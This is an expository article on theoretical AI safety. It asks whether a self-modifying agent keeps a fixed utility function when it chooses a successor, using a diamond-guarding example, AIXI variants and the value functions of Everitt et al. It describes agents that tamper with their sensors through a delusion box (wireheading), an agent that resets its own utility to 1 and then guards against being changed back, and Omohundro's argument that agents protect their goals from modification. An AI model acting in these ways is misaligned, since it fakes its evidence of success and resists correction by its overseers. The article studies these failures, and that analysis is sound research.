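# Does a self-modifying AI that cares about the world optimise a fixed utility function when it chooses its successor?

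## The question and a worked example

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that can rewrite its own code or write another program to take over its work. Researchers in theoretical AI safety have studied such agents for about two decades, mostly on paper, using probability and decision theory. One early design is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in the 2000s. It can rewrite any part of its source code, but only after proving that the rewrite benefits its expected future utility. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals from change, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still work towards it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised this argument mathematically and looked for situations in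 which it fails. They worried, for example, that an agent might replace its goal with a trivially easy one and then work only to survive.

People often say that an agent of this kind optimises a fixed utility function. Its goal is a function that scores outcomes, and it builds whichever successor will bring about the highest score. This description is clear enough when the agent can observe the score, as a chess program can check whether it has won, but much less clear when the goal is about the state of the world. The agent then has only its sensors to go by. It cannot observe the score directly, and nobody outside tells it.

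### A machine that guards a diamond

In this example, a machine's only task is to keep a diamond safe for a night. A theft is under way with probability 0.1. The machine has a camera that reads either "alarm" or "quiet", and the reading is right 90% of the time whether or not there is a thief. The machine can then lock the vault down or do nothing. A lockdown always stops a theft, but it scratches the diamond.

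The *world state* is the full description of how things are, including what the machine cannot sense, such as whether there is a thief, whether the diamond is still there, and whether it has a scratch. The machine receives only a *percept*, which is what its sensors deliver at one step, in this case a single word. It can receive either word whether or not there is a thief in the vault. This is *partial observability*, which means that different world states can produce the same percepts. The machine's *history* is the sequence of its actions and percepts so far, and a *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history.

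A policy that depends on the whole history can do better than one that depends only on the latest percept. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, describes a world with three states, the first two of which look identical to the agent. To get from the first to the third, the agent has to take two different actions in sequence. A rule that always takes the same action after the same percept never reaches the third state. A rule that picks actions at random gets there eventually, while a rule that remembers the first action can take the other one next.

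A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The machine's function, U, is 1 if the diamond stays in the vault unscratched, 0.8 if it stays but a lockdown has scratched it, and 0 if a thief takes it. U is a *world-based* utility function because it scores the world. A *percept-based* utility function scores what the agent senses, for example 1 for every "quiet" and 0 for every "alarm". Hibbard (2011) made much the same distinction in *Model-based Utility Functions*, which proposed that agents score a learned model of their environment, whereas earlier designs scored the agent's observations.

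Cifuentes observes that with a world-based utility function, a policy that depends on observations can achieve a goal about real states without the agent knowing it. This happens to the diamond machine on most nights. The camera reads "quiet", the machine does nothing, and the diamond stays there undamaged, but the machine has no way to confirm it.

The *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent gives to worlds before it has any percepts. The machine can calculate *expected utility*, which is the average of a utility function over possible worlds, weighted by someone's probabilities. The result depends on whose probabilities are used, and here they are the machine's own. It gives a theft a probability of 0.1 and takes its camera to be right 90% of the time, and both figures happen to be correct. There are four cases, since a theft may or may not happen and the camera may be right or wrong.

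| Case | Probability | U after a lockdown | U after doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief, camera reads "alarm" | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Thief, camera reads "quiet" | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0 |
| No thief, camera reads "alarm" | 0.09 | 0.8 | 1 |
| No thief, camera reads "quiet" | 0.81 | 0.8 | 1 |

Suppose the machine locks down on an alarm and otherwise does nothing. Its utility is 1 in the last case, 0.8 in both alarm cases (which together have probability 0.18), and 0 when a thief slips past the camera. Its expected utility is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.954. Always doing nothing yields 0.9 and always locking down yields 0.8. The perverse policy, which locks down on "quiet" and does nothing on "alarm", yields 0.746. The first policy is the best of the four.

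The machine can also calculate expected utility after it has seen the reading. Given an alarm, the chance of a thief is 0.09 / 0.18, or one half, so a lockdown is worth 0.8 and doing nothing is worth 0.5. Given "quiet", doing nothing is worth 0.81 / 0.82, about 0.988. U stays the same throughout the night, and the machine's highest available expected utility moves from 0.954 to either 0.8 or 0.988 only because its history has changed.

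Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, writes out the general case. Let τ be a complete course of events over N steps, with every hidden state z, every percept x and every action a. Under a policy π, the agent's model of the world gives each τ a probability Q(τ), which is a product with one factor for each thing that happens. For two steps it is

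$$Q(\tau) = p(z_1)\,p(x_1 \mid z_1)\,\pi(a_1 \mid h_1)\,T(z_2 \mid z_1, a_1)\,p(x_2 \mid z_2)\,\pi(a_2 \mid h_2)$$

The first three factors are the probability of the starting state, the probability of the first percept in that state, and the probability that the policy picks the first action after the history h. Each later step adds the probability that the new state follows from the previous state and action, the probability of the new percept in that state, and the probability that the policy picks the next action after the history so far. The expected utility of π is the sum of Q(τ) × U(τ) over all τ. The diamond table shows this sum for a single step.

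The formula shows where the difficulty lies. U takes in the whole of τ, hidden states included. The policy takes in only h. (U scores a course of events here and a world state in the diamond case, but little hangs on that. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), for example, the model gives every world state a complete record of the states before it, so a score for the last state can cover the whole course.)

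### Why a successor and a changed self are one problem

The *predecessor* is the agent that chooses the *successor*, which is the agent that acts afterwards. In self-modification, the two share a body.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats self-modification and building a new machine together. The two can seem as different as changing a habit and hiring a replacement. The survey traces this apparent difference to a picture of the agent as acting on its world from outside. An *embedded agent* is part of the world it models and acts on, so its future self and a machine it builds are both parts of the environment that its present actions will shape. Keeping its goals the same over time and building something that shares them are then the same task. The survey does allow for a difference of emphasis, since an agent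 that builds a helper from scratch faces more directly the problem of getting its goals into the new system at all.

Everitt and colleagues build the same idea into their notation. In their model every action has two parts,

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t, \pi_{t+1})$$

where the first part is something the agent does to the world and the second names the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that leaves itself alone is one that keeps naming the policy it already has. On this view even an agent that never touches its code picks a successor at every step, and the successor it picks is itself. (In a second version of the model the agent picks its next utility function, and the policy follows from that.)

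Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A learning program may behave differently on Tuesday than on Monday, but if one rule from histories to actions covers both days, it has followed a single policy. The model's utility functions score histories, so it assumes that a goal about the world, such as the one in the diamond problem, has already been turned into a number that the agent can compute from its actions and percepts.

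*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) divides the agent more finely still, into "agent-moments" that each make one decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify it, given the chance. A property *tiles* if an agent that has it does not prefer to create successors that lack it. The two moments need not belong to the same agent, and the paper also applies this definition of trust to a human deciding whether to trust an AI system.

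Now let the diamond machine choose a successor. It must hand over before the night begins and before it has any reading from the camera, and it has four candidates:

- A is an exact copy of the machine.
- B is the same, except that its camera is right 99% of the time.
- C is the same, except that a picture of a quiet vault covers the lens, and C takes the picture for a real view.
- D has a utility function that is the constant 1, and it does nothing.

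A will lock down on an alarm and otherwise do nothing, so it is worth 0.954 by the predecessor's probabilities. C is a small example of a known concern. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page about the AI safety problem of that name, describes a system that plans by predicting what its cameras will show, so it may find plans that tamper with the cameras to make everything look fine whatever is happening.

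### Three claims in one sentence

U is a function of world states, and the predecessor has nothing but its history. When it picks from A, B, C and D, what does it maximise, and is that thing fixed? It cannot be the value of U in the actual world, because the machine does not know which world is actual. An expected utility is something it can compute, but that depends on its probabilities as well as on U. To say that the agent "optimises a fixed utility function" skips over this. It also runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

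1. The mechanism claim: the agent contains U and computes with it when it chooses.
2. The as-if claim: the agent behaves as if it maximised U, whatever goes on inside it.
3. The inheritance claim: each successor goes on maximising the same U.

The as-if claim can hold where the mechanism claim fails. A box with two lines of code, one that locks down on "alarm" and one that does nothing on "quiet", would do exactly what A does on every night of the year, yet it contains no U, no prior and no averaging. Economists have long accepted this sort of as-if description, and they support it with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. As Levine presents it, the theorem concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. It assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences are never circular, that small changes in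 probability never flip a preference abruptly, and that mixing the same third lottery into both options never reverses a preference. Under these assumptions, there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The theorem is only about the pattern of preferences, so it holds whether or not the agent stores any such function.

Behaviour is also a poor guide to which U an agent has. The two-line box fits the U of the example, but it would fit equally well if a scratched diamond were worth 0.6, or any other value between 0.5 and about 0.98. Keep U as it is and change the prior, and the same policy remains the best for any probability of theft between about 0.03 and 0.69. Levine makes the general point: without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model of the world with a goal. (A more drastic version has it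 that any behaviour at all fits some utility function, and if so the as-if claim may explain rather little.)

An agent can also contain U and compute with it correctly, yet choose actions that score badly on U. In Levine's example, a delivery drone has a friendly goal but a faulty map that marks a stretch of highway as the customer's address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. This maximises expected utility by the drone's own probabilities but does terribly by anyone else's, so the as-if claim is incomplete unless it specifies whose probabilities it uses.

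Omohundro's argument is meant to establish the inheritance claim. That claim does not follow from the other two, so it needs its own argument, and Everitt and colleagues found that it holds for some ways of valuing the future and fails for others. Suppose the two-line box joins the list of candidates. By the predecessor's probabilities it is worth 0.954, exactly as much as A. A predecessor that contains U and maximises expected U perfectly therefore has no reason to prefer the successor that also contains U. If it happens to build the box, it will have used U to choose a successor that does not contain U, although the box still behaves as if it maximised U.

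Two successors with the same U are not necessarily equally good. A, B and C all contain the same U and compute with it in the same way. They differ only in what reaches them through the lens.

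## Turning sense data into a judgement about the world

The diamond machine gets all its information about the world from its camera. A sceptic could argue that the quantity it maximises must therefore be a function of its percepts, not of the diamond itself. Two readers made versions of this argument in comments on Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions*, a 2012 blog post. One asked how machines could tell real utility from apparent utility "when all they have to go on is sensory data". The other thought that no change to the equations could help, because a machine has to compute its measure of success somewhere, and the result determines what it does. Any machine that can alter the measure, and can learn that doing so raises its score, will then alter it. On this view, its builders can only keep it too ignorant to discover this or too restricted to do it.

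The sceptic is right that the utility the machine calculates depends only on what it has sensed and done. But whether the machine can gain by tampering with its senses depends on how it calculates that utility from its percepts.

### Belief states

Researchers usually describe the machine's situation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. A POMDP lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, and a utility or reward for each state. It also contains the two sets of probabilities in Levine's formula, T(s′ | s, a) for the next state and O(x | s′) for the percept in that state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

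The agent never receives s. What it can keep is a *belief state*, b, which gives each state its probability in the light of the history so far. After an action a and a percept x, the agent updates b to b′:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(x\mid s')\,\sum_{s} T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(x\mid s'')\,\sum_{s} T(s''\mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

The sum over s predicts the world's new state. Multiplying by O(x | s′) then gives more weight to the states in which x was likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

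In the vault, the machine's belief in a thief starts at 0.1. An alarm raises it to 0.5 and a "quiet" lowers it to about 0.012. Suppose the machine could take a second reading whose errors were independent of the first. Two alarms would bring the belief to 0.9. An alarm followed by a "quiet" would bring it back to exactly 0.1, and so would a "quiet" followed by an alarm. The machine can therefore forget the order of its readings, and everything else about them except this one number, without choosing any worse. (The number can take infinitely many values as readings pile up, so a real machine with a finite memory would have to round it.)

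### What goes into the estimate

Given a history h, the machine's estimate of U is

$$E[U\mid h]=\sum_w P(w\mid h)\,U(w),\qquad P(w\mid h)=\frac{P(w)\,P(h\mid w)}{P(h)}$$

where w runs over possible worlds. P(w) is the prior, and P(h | w) is the chance of receiving those percepts in world w, given what the agent did. The estimate is a function of the history, as the sceptic insists. But U, the prior and a model of the sensors all went into making it. Here are the estimates for every history the diamond machine could have by morning, with three different cameras. In each case the machine knows what sort of camera it has.

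| History | Camera right 90% of the time | Camera right 99% of the time | Picture over the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Quiet", does nothing | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| "Quiet", locks down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Alarm", does nothing | 0.5 | 0.083 | never happens |
| "Alarm", locks down | 0.8 | 0.8 | never happens |

U is the same throughout. A percept-based utility function with the values 0.988, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8 would also describe the machine with the 90% camera, but only until somebody changes the camera. With a better camera, an ignored alarm is worth 0.083, while the percept-based function still gives 0.5. The machine that contains U gets the new figure by putting a new sensor model into the same calculation.

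The picture over the lens also shows why tampering doesn't help the machine. It is certain to see "quiet", but it knows it would see that whether or not there was a thief, so its belief in a thief stays at 0.1. Seeing "quiet" through an uncovered camera would have made it more confident that there was no thief.

This is an instance of the *law of total expectation*, which states that the average of your possible future estimates, weighted by how likely you now think each one is, equals your present estimate. Let m be an act that changes what the sensors deliver but leaves everything that U scores alone, and hold the agent's later actions fixed. Then

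$$\sum_x P(x\mid h,m)\,E[U\mid h,m,x]=E[U\mid h,m]=E[U\mid h]$$

The left-hand side is the estimate of U that the agent expects to have after tampering with its sensors, and the right-hand side is its estimate without tampering. The two are equal, so by its own probabilities the agent cannot expect tampering alone to raise its estimate.

If the agent can adapt its later actions to what it sees, spoiling the sensors usually makes things worse. Choosing after a free observation is always at least as good, in expectation, as choosing before it:

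$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_a E[U\mid x,a]\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_x P(x)\,E[U\mid x,a]$$

For the diamond machine, the left-hand side is 0.954 and the right-hand side is 0.9, the value of doing nothing all night. The machine would lose 0.054 in value by covering its own lens.

These results hold only if the agent remembers what it did to the sensors and knows what effect that has. If a leaf blows across the lens and the agent fails to notice, its estimate will rise to 0.988 and stay there. The agent can still make such a mistake, even though the law rules out planning one.

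### Four candidates, ranked three ways

Besides the world, an agent's utility function could be about its percepts, its own actions, its internal states, or some mixture of these. The choice matters for the four candidate successors: A is the exact copy, B has the better camera, C doesn't know that a picture covers its lens, and D has the constant utility function. Suppose B knows how good its camera is and D has the same camera as A. Before the night begins, the predecessor can score the four successors in three ways.

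| Candidate | Predecessor's expectation of U | Chance that the camera shows "quiet" | Successor's own estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.954 | 0.82 | 0.954 |
| B | 0.9774 | 0.892 | 0.9774 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 0.988 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.82 | 1 |

A predecessor with the world-based function U builds B. One with the percept-based function, which rewards "quiet", builds C. A third predecessor scores its successor's internal states, in particular the number the successor will compute for how well things are going. It prefers C to A and B, and would prefer D to all three. It prefers C to B because B sometimes has to report an alarm, even though on a quiet night B reports 0.999, which is more than C ever does.

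For A and B, the predecessor's expectation equals the successor's average report by the law of total expectation, because both share the predecessor's U and prior and are right about their cameras. C is wrong about its camera and D has a different utility function, so their reports are useless to a predecessor that cares about the diamond.

*Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, a short blog post, warns programmers about this trap. Suppose they give an agent a function, CalculateUtility, that estimates U from what the agent knows at the time. If the agent looks for the action after which CalculateUtility will return the highest value, it would rather falsely believe it had succeeded than actually succeed, and it would prefer C to B. If it instead predicts the results of each action and applies its current CalculateUtility to those predictions, it still foresees that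 C will report 0.988. But it treats that report as a fact about C, works out that the diamond is safe with probability 0.9, and builds B.

Both agents compute a measure internally and choose the option that scores highest on it. The sceptic's argument that a machine must therefore want to alter its measure applies only to the first design, which scores options by the measure's future output. The second design scores the predicted world, in which a change to the measure is an event like any other, and usually a bad one.

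One commenter on the post objected that a typical AI program could not draw this distinction. If the program's goal is that some statement be true, and it believes whatever is in its knowledge base, then it can achieve the goal by writing the statement there. Another commenter replied that the agent only has to keep track of who believes what. It can infer that an action leads to a poor outcome and also that the action will make its future self believe the outcome is good. The reply seems right, but it requires a model that represents the outcome and the belief separately. The diamond machine passes the test because its model has one variable for the diamond and another for what C will compute. A program with a single entry for both would behave as the first commenter predicts.

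The argument also assumes that the agent is a single reasoner. *Superintelligence and wireheading*, another blog post, suggests that an agent with a utility function over world states might still tamper with itself if one part of its algorithm became far more capable than the rest. Tomasik (2015) agrees that agents whose goals depend on beliefs about the world can fake their own signals. He thinks many would choose not to because faking would serve their current values badly, but he calls this speculative and says experiments may prove it wrong.

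### AIXI and the delusion box

The mathematical work on this problem grew out of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats every possible world as a computer program q that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. A program that is ℓ(q) bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves its weight and simple worlds count for more. Programs that would have printed anything other than what the agent has actually seen drop out. Every percept x contains a reward, r(x). At step k of a lifetime of m steps, AIXI takes the action

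$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\big(r(x_k)+\dots+r(x_m)\big)\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The final sum is the total weight of the programs that would answer the actions a₁ to a_m with the percepts x₁ to x_m. The maxima and the other sums alternate because the agent acts, receives a percept, and acts again. No computer can carry out the full calculation, and AIXI is not part of any world it considers, which causes further problems. But AIXI is a precise model of an agent that learns about an unknown world and plans as well as possible.

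AIXI's rewards arrive through its sensors, so its goal is percept-based. Heinisch compares the rewards to bars on a screen. AIXI will make the bars as high as possible by any means it has, and its goal doesn't require them to reflect anything in the world beyond the screen.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), worked out what such agents would do if they could reach the screen. They imagined a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's sensors. At every step the agent can send the box a program that turns the world's real output into what the agent observes. They then gave the box to four agents that differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. Each agent has explored enough to be sufficiently sure that the box exists.

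The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, values the reward in its percepts, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, forever. If p is the agent's probability that the box exists and r̄ is the average reward it can earn honestly, using the box is worth more than p and not using it is worth less than 1 − p(1 − r̄). The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is 2/3 if honest work earns 0.5 on average.

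The goal-seeking agent gets a payoff of 1 when its observations match some goal, halved for every step of delay, so it programs the box to show the shortest matching sequence of observations. If faking the observations takes three steps and honest work takes ten, the agent will prefer faking as long as it has more than a 2⁻⁷ (about 0.8%) chance of working. The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, so it programs the box to show something predictable.

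The knowledge-seeking agent prefers histories that it considers improbable, because they eliminate the largest number of possible worlds. The box can only show it what it has programmed the box to show, so staring at the box teaches it nothing further about the world behind. Ring and Orseau argue that it will not use the box consistently. (Strictly, their argument covers a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to act similarly. They present all four results as arguments and not as full proofs.)

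The sceptic can cite the first three agents as evidence. But the knowledge-seeking agent is a problem for the sceptic, because its utility is also a function of its history, computed using a prior. A utility function can take only histories as input and still give the agent a reason to keep observing the world.

The damage also varies by agent. The reinforcement-learning agent fakes only the reward and can still receive its other percepts, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace their view of the world and can no longer perceive it. Researchers call this kind of behaviour *wireheading*, after rats that neglected food to press a lever that stimulated their brains' reward centres.

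*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes keeping the reward signal but using it as evidence from which the agent learns a utility function. A constraint on the agent's actions removes the incentive to tamper. Because the constraint refers only to the agent's beliefs, the designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering.

### Moving the goal inside the sum over worlds

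Heinisch proposes replacing the sum of rewards in AIXI's formula with a utility U(a₁:ₘ, x₁:ₘ) for the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Rewards are a special case, since the utility of a history can be defined as the sum of its rewards. The designer has to write the whole function in advance, which is harder, but Heinisch argues that it is also safer.

Within weeks, Alex Mennen objected in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) that the new function still scores only what the agent can see. The function also takes the agent's actions as input, so it could penalise any that look like tampering. But the agent would exploit any gap in the list of penalties, so the list would have to be perfect.

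Mennen's alternative starts from the thought that a world program together with the agent's actions determines everything that happens, seen or unseen. That pair is therefore what the utility function should score. AIXI's formula already contains a sum over programs, but the rewards stand outside it. Moving them inside the sum changes nothing, since they don't depend on q, and once they are there U can take their place:

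$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\;\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The percepts now do a different job. They determine which programs remain in the sum, and U scores what happens in those programs.

Heinisch answered in the comments that this was a special case of the history-based scheme. After some corrections on both sides, she and Mennen arrived at the conversion. For each history, take the programs consistent with it, average U over them using their weights, and call the result the utility of the history:

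$$\bar U(a_{1:m},x_{1:m})=\frac{\sum_q U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

Both sums run over the programs that fit the history, so the formula is again E[U | h], with AIXI's prior. An agent that maximises Ū chooses the same actions as one that maximises Mennen's formula, so the sceptic's claim and Mennen's are both true of it. But a designer who wrote Ū directly would have to judge every sequence of percepts, including those that a delusion box could produce. With U, the designer judges worlds instead, and the formula gives the probability of each world from the percepts.

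### What U must do with an arbitrary program

Mennen says that all U has to do is compute everything that happens when the agent acts in a given program, and decide how desirable it is. This is difficult because the sum includes every program that fits the history, and the programs don't label what their parts represent. One might track the vault atom by atom, another might keep a list of objects, and a third might store the same facts in a code so compressed that no part of its memory corresponds to the diamond. U has to find the diamond in each program or establish that it isn't there, and the designer has to write U before knowing which program is right.

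Heinisch objected that if U has to give delusion its proper score, somebody still has to specify which programs contain delusion boxes, which she thought was the old problem in different words. Mennen replied that some programs will produce the same percepts as another program while doing something else in the background, and that the agent takes both kinds of program into account.

Suppose two programs both print "quiet" all night. One simulates a vault, a diamond and a working camera, and the other only prints the word. The second is far shorter, so it has far more weight. If U correctly treats the second program as containing no diamond whatever the agent does, that program adds the same amount to the value of every action and doesn't affect the choice. The agent then acts on the worlds that have a diamond to guard. If U wrongly treats the printed word as a safe diamond, the agent goes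 back to seeking "quiet" readings. Mennen's approach therefore removes the need for a separate rule against wireheading, but it requires a U that never makes this mistake on any program.

A commenter on *Save the princess*, a 2013 follow-up post, makes the related criticism that proposals of this kind assume U already covers every computable *ontology*, meaning every set of things and states that a program could use to model the world. The commenter thinks this works if one takes AIXI's mathematics literally, with an agent of unlimited computing power in a world that an ordinary computer could run, but doubts that it works when the world is at least as computationally complex as the agent.

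For endless lifetimes, Mennen also requires U to be continuous. This means that if a series of action sequences agrees with some endless sequence for longer and longer, their utilities must approach the utility of that sequence. The requirement excludes cases like the following. An agent can output a or b at every step. Its utility is 1 − 1/n if its first b comes at step n, and 0 if it never outputs b. Waiting one more step is always slightly better, so the agent waits for ever and gets a utility of 0. Continuity therefore allows a goal like "keep the diamond safe tonight" but rules out "sell it eventually, and the later the better".

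### Learning a model first

Hibbard asks less of the utility function. His agent works in two steps. From its history it first infers a single model of its environment, q₀, the program that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q), where ρ is the prior. This program can contain chance events, so one program can stand for a world that is partly random. The agent then evaluates its history by averaging over the hidden states z that the model might have gone through:

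$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\;u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

U now has to apply to one learned model at a time, rather than to every program that fits the history. The designer describes the thing that matters, such as the health of a particular person, and the agent has to match this description to some part of the model, which is a large problem. If the description matches nothing, the agent either fails or keeps learning to look for a match. Hibbard admits that the method can't work for a designer who knows nothing about the environment, but he thinks people who build agents for the physical world know enough.

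Choosing a single model discards uncertainty that Mennen's sum takes into account. If the evidence favours a clear lens over a covered one by 60 to 40, Hibbard's agent evaluates its history as though the lens were certainly clear.

Hibbard tests the idea on a toy world with three hidden on-off variables. The agent's sensors show two of them, and it earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. The variables mostly repeat a cycle of seven patterns, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it make its sensors show whatever it likes. After a training period, it has very probably learned the rules, including what the delusion box does. It then leaves the box alone, because faking its sensor data would make it miss slips and guess less accurately.

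In a second toy world, the agent has to predict a variable it can see. It scores 0.875 on average with real sensor data and 0.5 with faked data. This result depends on the history including the agent's actions. If u could depend only on observations, the agent could not account for having blinded itself.

These are two examples, as Hibbard says, and not a proof about all such agents. He also identifies a case in which the protection lapses. If the world is fully deterministic and the agent has learned it perfectly, further observation has no value, so the agent has no particular reason to keep its sensors honest. (Hibbard shows separately that, under certain assumptions, the agent would not rewrite its utility function either.)

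The agent's judgement about the world depends on its model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts this but argues that an agent with a bad model faces simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

### Worlds that stop sending percepts

All these formulas assume that a world program keeps printing percepts for as long as the agent needs them. Many programs don't, and no algorithm can filter out all the ones that stop. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) ask how an agent should interpret such programs in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

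Suppose one hypothesis gives probability 0.8 to a first reading of "quiet", 0.5 to "quiet" followed by "quiet", and 0.2 to "quiet" followed by "alarm". The two continuations add up to 0.7, so 0.1 is unassigned. A common interpretation is that this 0.1 is the chance that the agent dies after the first reading. The agent then needs a utility for histories that end as well as for those that go on forever. Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to treat the 0.1 as ignorance, meaning that something comes next but the hypothesis does not specify what. The agent then has a set of possible probability distributions. They study the Choquet integral, which evaluates each policy by the least favourable distribution in the set.

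Whether stopping is interpreted as death or as ignorance can change which action the agent chooses. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the world stops before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. If stopping is death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If stopping is ignorance, the agent assumes the lowest possible reward, which is 1 in this world, for every missing step. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it. The two interpretations agree when a reward of 0 is possible and no reward is negative, because the lowest possible reward is then 0, the same as after death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tracks an agent's chance of dying, and they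 add that ignorance by itself does not justify assuming the worst.

An agent that collects rewards clearly loses by dying, because it misses every reward it would have collected afterwards. The diamond machine's U gives no value to the machine itself. If a hypothesis predicts "quiet" until midnight and nothing afterwards, a thief may have smashed the machine and taken the diamond, or the camera may have failed while the diamond stayed safe. The machine's history is the same in both cases, but U is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

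## Choosing a successor whose behaviour can be predicted

The diamond machine's utility function assigns no value to the machine itself, so putting a successor in charge of the vault does not in itself reduce utility. The choice depends on how the successor will behave, which the machine can predict for A, B, C and D, for every camera reading. According to a well-known argument, an agent in this position will give its successor the same goal.

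### Omohundro's argument

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) considers any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system is built. Changing its own software is an unusual action because it affects everything the system does afterwards. A more efficient algorithm will help it for ever, but a change that subtly alters its goal may make it behave badly, by its current standards, from then on. Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that will start to work against its original goal if a mutation or a malicious suggestion gives it the goal of burning books.

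The system therefore has reason to study itself before it changes anything, to write out its goal as an explicit utility function, and to protect that function. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the paper behind the talk, Omohundro calls a botched rewrite of the goal a catastrophe from the system's current point of view.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates the core of the argument with an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which is considering switching to thumbtacks. Because it has not switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. It will therefore probably keep its old goal.

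This reasoning assumes that the agent foresees what its altered version would do and judges the result by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues treated each assumption as a design choice and asked what happens to agents built without one of them.

### Three ways to value a successor

Since every action in their model also names the next policy or utility function, the initial policy π₁ picks only the first action. That action names π₂, which picks the second action and names π₃, and so on. (The agent has to choose among names, such as the texts of computer programs, because there are always more policies than options a policy could output. Some policies go without a name, but the paper proves that one can always add a name for an optimal policy.)

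At each step, a utility function gives the history so far a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies each number by one more factor of γ than the one before, then adds up the results. Since γ is below 1, later steps count for less.

The agent picks its actions with a *value function*, which estimates the total utility it will get. Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions. Let h be the history so far, a_k the action at step k, and h′ the history after a_k and the next percept. Q is the value of taking a_k after h, V^π(h) is the value of the action that policy π would pick after h, and E is an average over percepts, weighted by the probabilities the agent assigns them.

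The *hedonistic* value function is

$$Q^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h,a_k)=E\big[u_{k+1}(h')+\gamma\,V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h')\big]$$

Here u_{k+1} is the utility function that the action installs. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by whatever utility function it will have at that point.

The *ignorant* value function is

$$Q_t^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(h,a_k)=E\big[u_t(h')+\gamma\,V_t^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(h')\big]$$

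At time t, this agent judges the future by u_t, its utility function at that time. But the same policy π appears on both sides of the equation, so the agent calculates as if π will go on acting even if a_k replaces it.

The *realistic* value function is

$$Q_t^{\mathrm{re}}(h,a_k)=E\big[u_t(h')+\gamma\,V_t^{\mathrm{re},\pi_{k+1}}(h')\big]$$

This agent also judges by its present utility function, but it expects the next action to come from π_{k+1}, the policy that a_k names.

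The diamond machine can use each of these methods to rate A, which is an exact copy of the machine, and D, which has the constant utility function 1 and does nothing.

| Value function | Utility function that judges | Policy that the calculation expects | Value of A | Value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The successor's | Either | 0.954 | 1 |
| Ignorant | The predecessor's | The predecessor's | 0.954 | 0.954 |
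| Realistic | The predecessor's | The successor's | 0.954 | 0.9 |

The realistic predecessor values D at 0.9 because that is the value of doing nothing all night under U. The hedonistic predecessor values D at 1 because D's own utility function assigns it that value. The ignorant predecessor can't distinguish A from D because it expects its own policy to run the vault whichever it chooses. It would also assign 0.954 to a successor that locked down on "quiet" and did nothing on "alarm", although the true value of that policy is 0.746.

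Theorem 14 of the paper generalises the hedonistic result. No utility function in the model can exceed 1 at any step, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). A policy that installs the constant function 1 at every step reaches this maximum whatever it does in the world. Everitt and colleagues describe an AI that plays chess by submitting its moves as text. It finds a bug that lets it reset its own utility function to 1 by submitting a command, and after that it only has to make sure nobody changes it back. At worst, such an agent cares only about survival and is hard to stop, though other hedonistic agents might not mind being switched off.

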